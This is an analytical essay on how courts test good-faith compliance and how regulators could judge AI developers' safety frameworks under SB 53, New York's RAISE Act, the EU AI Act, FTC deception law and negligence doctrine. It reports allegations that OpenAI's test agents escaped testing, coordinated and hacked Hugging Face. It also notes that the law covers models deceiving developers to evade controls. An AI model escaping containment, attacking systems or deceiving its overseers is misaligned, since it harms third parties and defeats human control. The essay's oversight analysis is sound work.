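# How courts test good faith compliance, and how regulators could apply the same tests to AI companies' safety commitments

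## What good faith compliance means and what AI safety frameworks promise

Good faith compliance means trying to achieve the purpose of a duty, not only meeting its formal requirements. An employer does not comply in good faith if it attends every bargaining session with its workers' union, brings proposals and answers letters on time, but intends from the first day never to sign an agreement. The same is true of a company that builds powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, publishes a policy for testing them for dangerous abilities and runs the tests, but releases each model on the planned date whatever the tests found. Both could hand an inspector a complete file, but this is only paper compliance, which means having the documents and procedures an obligation requires without doing what they are for.

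American labour law has dealt with questions of employers' good faith since 1935, but these questions are newer for AI companies. Their safety policies were purely voluntary until 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began requiring large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it. Someone must now decide what counts as compliance, and courts have faced much the same problem in other areas of law.

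### Two senses of good faith

Lawyers use "good faith" in two senses. In the subjective sense, a person acts in good faith if they believe what they say and are really trying to do what they undertook. The objective sense is reasonable conduct, which a court judges by how sensible people in the same position behave. Some laws require both. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, defines good faith as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". English contract law has no general duty of good faith, but judges will enforce one that the parties wrote into their contract, and sometimes read one into long-term relationships.

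A party can satisfy either sense of good faith without satisfying the other. A laboratory whose staff sincerely believe that a weak set of tests is enough has an honest purpose but may still be acting unreasonably. An employer can make only moves that a reasonable negotiator might make and still intend to wreck the talks. The two senses also require different evidence. Courts infer purpose from conduct, documents and timing because nobody can observe it directly. Judging reasonableness requires a standard, usually the practice of comparable firms, which is hard to establish in a field with a dozen or so such firms and no settled method.

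### Four kinds of duty

What counts as good faith also depends on what the party promised in the first place.

| The duty is to | Example | What an assessor has to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| achieve a result | A builder promises a roof that does not leak. | Does it leak? How hard the builder tried hardly matters. |
| follow a procedure | A public agency must take comments before it adopts a rule. | Did each step happen, and did it happen before the decision? |
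| make an effort | A drug company promises reasonable efforts to win approval for a drug it has bought. | What did the company try and spend, and how much should it have? |
| speak truthfully | A listed company must not mislead investors about its sales. | Was the statement true, and what did the speaker know? |

An assessor who picks the wrong test will get the wrong answer. If the drug fails in trials, that alone does not show that the company broke its promise, because it never promised approval. Conversely, an agency can follow a required procedure without acting in good faith, for example by collecting every comment and reading none of them. Procedural duties are the easiest to satisfy on paper, so the law often adds a requirement of good faith to them.

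Collective bargaining is the standard example. Once American workers have chosen a union, the employer and the union must meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith about pay, hours and conditions. But the law lets each side refuse any particular proposal, so hard bargaining is lawful. Surface bargaining, which means holding talks with no intention of reaching agreement, is unlawful, but it can look like hard bargaining to the other side.

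Efforts clauses are contract terms that promise a level of effort toward a result rather than the result itself. Parties use them when the outcome depends on something they do not control, such as a regulator's approval. If the deal goes wrong, a court has to decide how hard the party should have tried, and whether to judge its effort against its own usual practice or that of other companies.

A consent decree is a negotiated settlement that a judge enters as a court order. For instance, a police department might agree to retrain its officers and report every use of force. The judge can punish a breach as contempt, and often relies on an independent monitor for the facts. Eventually, the judge must decide whether the department has done enough for the order to end.

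### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, testing and reducing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Its central commitments are if-then promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, has all the usual parts.

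Google starts from thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. To set them, its staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Google has set levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyber attacks, for harmful manipulation of people, and for AI research itself, where the fear is that models could speed up AI development beyond what society can manage. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, compared with having no generative AI, to add expected harm "at severe scale". The April version added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

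Google commits to a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, using added tools and computing power, because outsiders will later do the same. They also set alert thresholds to warn them if a model might cross a critical level before the next assessment. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its own reviewers accept the remaining risk. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

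Safeguards cover either security or deployment. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can strip out its protections. Google recommends a grade of security for each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use and verifying who the users are. For a model at a critical level, staff also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the release is safe enough.

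The release decision depends on that work. Google promises not to release a model that has reached one of its levels until "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. Those reviewers may weigh how well the safeguards stood up to testing, how wide the release will be and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. For misuse risks, they may also consider whether a rival's public model already offers the same ability with weaker protection. Google reasons that its own release would then add little danger, so a competitor's weaker protection can make a release acceptable.

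Google's framework covers internal governance in one paragraph, which describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with a route for escalating disagreements but names no committee or officer. At least once a year, Google reviews the framework and assesses its own adherence to it, and its corporate governance bodies review the results.

Google's commitments include all four kinds of duty. The promise to assess a new model before its first outside release is procedural, and dated records would mostly settle whether Google kept it. The promise to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level is worded as a duty of result, but Google decides what is acceptable. It also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so an outsider can test little more than whether the decision was honest and reasonable. Google promises effort when it says it "seeks"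 to give models suitable tools during testing and "aims" to tell governments about an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The duty to be truthful applies to whatever Google publishes about its own performance, such as the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers that model's assessment against the capability levels in each area of risk.

Gemini 4 Argon also shows why a good outcome is weak evidence of good faith. On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold the model, its most powerful, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A working framework should sometimes lead to that decision, but a company might also make it for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, without using the framework. To tell these apart, an assessor would need to know who decided, when,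 and which test results they had.

### How the Seoul commitments spread the practice

The idea came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The AI company Anthropic adopted the first such policy that year, on 19 September according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Google DeepMind's version history dates Google's first version to 17 May 2024.

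Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models at every stage of development and use, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain how they would keep their models within those thresholds. They also promised to be transparent with the public about their approach. The most demanding term, in the UK government's summary, was a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

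Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve that have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

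The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), last revised in March 2026, also gives the figure as twelve. New legal duties may have pushed the number up since then, but the report's full edition of February 2026 still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

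The twelve frameworks promise different things. METR found that all of them address accountability and how the company will update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The other four companies set no conditions for halting development, although they had signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Anthropic was among the eight, but in February 2026 it dropped its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such changes.

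### Who grades the promise

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, saw a persistent gap between the frameworks companies publish and what they do. This amounts to a general charge that companies comply only on paper, which is hard to assess because the companies hold much of the evidence. Five leading developers have since published or updated fuller frameworks, but these sometimes still lack independent audits and clear decision authority, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

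A dispute over one Google release shows the difficulty. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for a new evaluation when an update brought a material increase in performance, and Gallagher alleges that Google relied on the old one. A Google spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further safety tests had cleared the update for launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the update with separate documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model. That inference may be wrong, but Google wrote the "material increase" standard, decided whether it applied, and reported that the model had passed.

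Pressure can also bias honest judgments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to a capability could mean a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But people under such pressure can sincerely lean the same way on every close question, and a test of honest purpose alone would not catch them.

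There was a reasonable case for letting the companies go first, as Gallagher accepts, because they understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. But in the older fields, someone else makes the final decision on whether a party has met its duty. The National Labor Relations Board judges the employer, the other side to a contract can sue over a half-hearted effort, and the judge who entered a consent decree decides when it ends. AI companies began publishing frameworks with no such outsider in place, and even under SB 53 each company still drafts its own. This leaves open who decides whether a company has kept a promise that it wrote, interprets and grades itself.

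## Which safety commitments the law can enforce

An assessor has to begin with the legal duty behind a promise, because a company that breaks a purely voluntary promise may have broken no law. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can sue those that don't. Other laws cover the same promises less directly. Deception law applies if the company misdescribed what it was doing, and negligence law may apply if its carelessness harmed someone.

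### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The words "implement" and "comply with" make the framework's contents enforceable. Without them, a developer could satisfy the requirement by writing and publishing a framework it didn't follow.

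The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill.

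A law that holds each company to its own safety framework gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer whose framework requires a fresh evaluation before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a rival whose framework leaves the choice to its managers can lawfully skip the same evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for this design on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

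A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned false statement, fails to report a serious incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that ceiling from $10 million late in the bill's passage. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is far less. The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which the statute does not explain. Releasing a model without a promised test might count as one violation, or as one for each day the model stays available.

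The law also makes companies produce some of the evidence. With each new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. The Attorney General can compare this dated public statement about compliance with the company's internal records.

The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the duty to comply. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, bodily injury or harm from such a risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July 2026, AI agents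 that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's position was that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. This does not show whether OpenAI kept to its framework, since a developer can break a promise about monitoring without causing a reportable incident.

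All of this wording is from the act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. California's 2026 session produced two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists among the session's most discussed bills. An assessor should use the code as it stood on the day of the alleged breach, because courts presume that a new statute does not change past duties.

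### Where good faith is a defence

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

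The word "and" means that the developer needs both subjective and objective good faith. Suppose a head of safety announces that all the promised tests are complete, believing it but not having checked. That statement is honest but probably unreasonable, in which case the exception does not protect it. The exception also does not protect an executive who makes the same announcement based on records that look complete, but who knows from a private message that one test never ran.

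The exception also covers only statements. It applies to "this subdivision", which contains just the ban on false statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, and neither that duty nor the penalty for breaching it has a good faith exception. Suppose a company promises in its framework to get an outside review before release, but staff honestly misread the framework and skip the review. If the company then announces that it followed its framework, the exception may cover the announcement but not the failure to get the review.

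A company might argue that judges should read a tolerance for honest mistakes into the word "comply". The act's structure makes this difficult, because courts usually assume that lawmakers who put an exception in one place and left it out of another did so on purpose. The difference also makes practical sense, because statements about catastrophic risk involve uncertain science, and companies might say very little if every honest error brought a penalty. But a company writes its own framework, so it can avoid promising what it cannot do.

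Good faith can still matter to the duty to comply. If the framework promises only reasonable efforts or an honest judgment, an honest and reasonable attempt complies. A court could also treat an innocent breach as less severe when it sets the penalty. And a company can dispute what its framework required. OpenAI did so when a watchdog group accused it of breaking SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026).

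### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have followed California. After amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the legislature, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 also covers safety frameworks and incident reporting, and adds outside audits. Its duties and penalties may differ from California's, so an assessor working under it should take them from the Illinois act itself.

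The European Union's AI Act works differently, because it imposes safety duties directly, whatever the company has promised.

| Law | Main duty | Who verifies | Maximum penalty | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it; make no false statements about compliance | The Attorney General, by suing | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
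| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and comply with it; report safety incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General sues | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

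The duties in the EU's AI Act are broad, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 with more detail on how to meet them. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to write a safety and security framework, follow it and report to the AI Office on each model. Signing is optional, and while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. Companies therefore have much less to gain from promising little, since a weak framework does not reduce their duties under the Act.

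Fault also matters more in Europe, where the Commission can fine a developer only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A careful company that makes an honest mistake may therefore avoid a fine there but still owe a penalty in California. The sums also differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million.

### When a broken promise is a deception

American law punished businesses that misled the public long before any state regulated frontier AI. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive, so a company can be liable even if it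 honestly believed its statement.

Section 5 of the FTC Act can make a voluntary promise enforceable, as it did with privacy policies. In the 1990s no general federal law required websites to have a privacy policy, but once companies published them, the FTC treated breaking them as deception. It charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled under an order that became final in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The main weakness of section 5 is that a first violation usually leads to an order without a fine, and large penalties come only if the company breaks the order, as happened with Facebook. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the FTC's usual way of getting refunds for consumers.

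A safety framework is harder to enforce than a privacy policy. Someone choosing a chatbot probably cares who can read their conversations but may never have heard of a threshold for biological weapons, so a company could argue that its statements about that threshold changed nobody's choice. The FTC would answer that it presumes express claims to be material, and that business customers do read safety documents. Safety frameworks also make promises about future conduct. Such a promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, but a later change of mind does not by itself make it deceptive.

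Courts also distinguish statements of fact from expressions of hope. In 2017 a federal appeals court held that Hewlett-Packard had not deceived investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke, because such codes are aspirational. But in 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursue fraud claims against the software company SolarWinds over a statement on its website that described specific password and access controls. The SEC alleged that the company's internal records contradicted the statement. The judge dismissed claims over vaguer press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false. Both cases concerned investors, but the same distinction applies to AI companies' safety commitments. An assessor can check "we monitor every test" against the logs, but probably can't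 check "we take safety seriously" that way.

The FTC has begun to look at AI developers' safety practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean the agency has found a violation.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader than section 5. It bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, again with no need to prove intent. "Unlawful" covers a breach of almost any other law, so a company that violates SB 53 could also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

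That could let private plaintiffs sue. They cannot recover SB 53's civil penalty, but anyone who has lost money or property through unfair competition can ask a judge for an injunction. The California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that a plaintiff could base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed the statute's own right to sue. SB 53 also expressly preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A company would reply that lawmakers wanted only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. The text supports the plaintiffs slightly better because it reserves only the civil penalty to the Attorney General, but the question remains open.

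In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent harm. Much of their evidence is the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Such warnings help a company defend itself against a charge of deception, but they also help a plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger.

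### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case is the most important test so far of whether a safety promise can support a deception claim. Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

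The attack lasted about two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) summarises the state's allegations that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

California Attorney General Bonta bases his deception claim on differences between what OpenAI said and what it did. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI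 missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. One of the policies is the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework called for.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, and Bonta seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, even though a failure to do what a framework requires sounds like a violation of SB 53. He may have chosen these laws for several reasons. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can rely on any misleading statement to the public, wherever OpenAI made it, and does not have to prove that the monitoring promise concerned catastrophic risk. He can also ask for an injunction, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a penalty. The nuisance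 claim does not require a broken promise, because it rests on the danger that the tests allegedly pose to anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

Bonta is asking for an injunction, an end to the alleged nuisance, the return of money and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million penalty, and courts have been willing to count large numbers of violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, counting individual marketing communications as separate violations.

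The number of incidents will probably matter a lot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An assessor would want the date of each incident, because incidents before a public assurance of control are strong evidence that the assurance was misleading. Later incidents are weaker evidence of that, though they may support the claim that the testing is still dangerous.

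OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's spokesperson, the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Most of that happened after the attack, so it is more relevant to whether an injunction is needed than to whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true. The spokesperson also objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That is a weak defence of OpenAI's own statements, but it could matter more if the court were deciding whether OpenAI had been careful. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations.

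### Frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. It does not depend on a promise, but a published framework can help a court decide what reasonable care required. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, claiming negligence, deception and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026).

A company's own rules are usually admissible evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a police department's safety rules in deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. But such rules do not normally set the legal standard. Indiana's Supreme Court explained why in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), after a customer slipped on a wet floor. The court reasoned that a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires,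 and that companies would write weaker rules if every internal rule became a legal minimum. The same worry applies to AI developers, whose frameworks are public.

Other companies' frameworks are also evidence of what the industry considers normal. Most published frameworks set capability thresholds, so a developer without any would need to explain why. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. OpenAI's point that every major laboratory has the same problem would therefore help its defence in a negligence case, but the company might still be found liable.

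SB 53 may give plaintiffs a stronger argument. California law presumes that a person who broke a statute was careless if the breach caused the kind of injury that lawmakers wanted to prevent, to someone they wanted to protect. Since SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its framework, an injured person could argue that breaking the framework creates this presumption. The company would respond that SB 53 is a transparency law with a single enforcer. But the legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to foreseeable risks, and it left duties under other laws intact. Courts would have to decide whether that is enough for the presumption to apply.

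Even if the breach were clear, the plaintiff would have to show that the promised precaution would probably have prevented the harm. That is difficult if the company skipped a test, because nobody knows what the result would have been. Courts also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, which may be the main losses from a cyberattack.

### Promises that no law reaches

Some safety promises, such as the Seoul commitments of 2024, remain outside all of these laws. The companies made the commitments to governments, but no treaty or statute backs them. A member of the public cannot normally sue for breach of contract, because the companies made no bargain with the public. SB 53 does not require a signatory to keep the commitments if the company is too small or its models use too little computing power.

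A large developer can also choose which document SB 53 applies to. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the act in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, the Attorney General would have to show that this document is also part of the company's framework under the act. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a promise to protect users from lesser harms, such as milder forms of manipulation, may fall outside that definition even if it appears in the compliance framework.

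A company that falsely claims to have kept a voluntary promise may be misleading the public, so deception law offers some help. It helps much less when a company openly drops a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but does not require it to keep the old promise.

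## Working out what a commitment requires

Once an assessor knows which law applies, they have to decide what the company's words mean. Developers accused of breaking their frameworks tend to answer that their promise did not cover their conduct, as OpenAI did when it called its own wording "ambiguous". Courts settle what a text means before they ask whether anyone disobeyed it. This order matters because an assessor who already knows what the company did can easily pick the reading that condemns or excuses it.

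### How courts read disputed words

Judges start with what the words would ordinarily mean to a reasonable reader who knew the setting. A meaning the writer had in mind but never expressed does not count. Under California's Civil Code, judges give a contract's words their ordinary and popular sense unless the parties used them technically. Safety frameworks contain many technical terms, so their reasonable reader is someone who knows the field and understands, for instance, that "red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

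Judges also read the document as a whole. They avoid any reading that would leave a clause without effect, and when a specific term conflicts with a general one, they usually follow the specific term.

A text is ambiguous only if a reasonable reader who has considered the context could still accept either meaning, so disagreement between the two sides is not enough. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S. International Sales* (1960), a Swiss buyer ordered frozen "chicken", expecting young birds for frying, and received old ones fit only for stewing. Judge Henry Friendly found that the word alone could mean either. He then considered the rest of the contract, the negotiations, the poultry trade's usage and the market price, and ruled against the buyer because it had not proved the narrower meaning. An AI developer that claims ambiguity should likewise have to point to something in its framework, or in the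 field's usage, that supports its reading. A spokesperson's explanation after the release would not be enough, since it shows only that the company disagrees.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

When real doubt remains about what a contract means, a court can apply *contra proferentem* and read the doubtful words against the party that drafted them. The drafter could have written more clearly, and without the rule might benefit from having been vague. American courts apply it most often to insurance policies. The US Supreme Court stressed in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019) that the rule is a last resort, because it does not help a judge find out what the parties meant. English courts now make little use of it between businesses of equal strength, but consumers there have a statutory right to the reading that favours them.

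Under the doctrine of fair notice, however, the government may not punish someone for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not reasonably have known. A leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995). General Electric had been cleaning toxic chemicals out of old transformers with a solvent, then distilling the solvent for reuse. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. The court found the EPA's reading permissible but threw out the fine. It held that an agency may fine a company only if one acting in good faith could identify the required standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's public statements. In this case, even the EPA had struggled to say what its rules meant.

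In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings of indecency against two television networks because the Federal Communications Commission had toughened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after the broadcasts. The Court said rules must be clear so that people know what the law requires of them and officials do not enforce it arbitrarily. Similarly, in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Court confirmed that a judge should not hold someone in civil contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred their conduct. The doubt must be objectively reasonable, so a sincere but far-fetched reading does not protect them.

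Consent decrees have their own rule, set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971), that courts follow the decree's wording rather than the purpose one side had in agreeing to it. A 1920 decree barred Armour, a meatpacker, from dealing in groceries or owning any interest in a grocery business. Half a century later Greyhound, a bus company with food subsidiaries, bought most of Armour's stock. The government argued that this defeated the decree's purpose of keeping meatpacking and groceries apart. The justices disagreed by four votes to three, because the ban on Armour owning a grocery business did not cover a grocery business buying Armour. Another paragraph of the decree bound the companies' "successors and assigns", which showed that the parties knew how to cover later owners when they wanted to.

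The majority held that a court must determine a decree's scope "within its four corners", without considering what one side hoped to achieve. Each side had given up the chance of winning at trial in return for an agreed text, and a judge who later added to that text would change the bargain. The Court softened this rule in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975), which lets judges consider the circumstances in which the parties made the decree and any technical meaning its words had for them.

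### When the accused wrote the rule

Under SB 53, the developer drafts the text, as an insurer does, but the state enforces it with a penalty, as the EPA did against General Electric. The statute does not specify whether ambiguous text should be read for or against the developer.

There is a good case for reading ambiguous wording against the developer. General Electric had no control over the EPA's wording, whereas a developer writes its own framework and can amend it. If ambiguity always favoured the developer, developers could protect themselves by writing vague frameworks. Deception law already puts the risk of unclear wording on the speaker. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. Courts also resolved doubts about the wording of a published railway tariff against the railway, which had drafted the tariff and was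 legally bound by it once it was filed with a regulator. But those cases mostly decided what a customer owed for freight, so they are a limited precedent for fining a developer.

The case for the developer starts with that difference. Once SB 53 orders a company to "comply" with its framework, the framework works as law, and the constitutional limits on punishment still apply even though the defendant wrote the text. The concern in *Fox* about arbitrary enforcement also remains, since an Attorney General with a dozen loosely worded frameworks could choose which company's wording to read strictly. Harsh readings might also lead companies to promise less. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the commitments in a framework, so a company that lost a case over an unclear promise could replace "will" with "may".

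The *Armour* rule is of limited help to developers, because it rests on the idea that a decree records a compromise between opponents, and nobody bargained with the developer over its framework. A framework has one author, often with stated aims, and a court can fairly use those aims to interpret it. An assessor should still follow the rule in enforcing only what the company wrote, not what it should have written. If the text doesn't address a point, the most a contract lawyer could do is invoke the implied covenant, the duty of good faith that courts use to fill gaps.

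The best solution is probably to decide what a promise means separately from whether to punish a breach, as the judges did in *General Electric*. An assessor could read a doubtful promise against the developer when deciding what it must do from now on, but penalise only breaches that the developer could have recognised at the time. The developer's internal records would be important evidence of what it could have recognised. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programmes, the Supreme Court held that a defendant's state of mind depends on what it actually believed when it made its claims, so a reasonable reading that its lawyers thought of later was no defence. The case concerned a fraud statute, but the same reasoning suits safety frameworks well. If a developer's own staff read a promise strictly and the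 company released the model anyway, it would have little basis for claiming that it lacked notice.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

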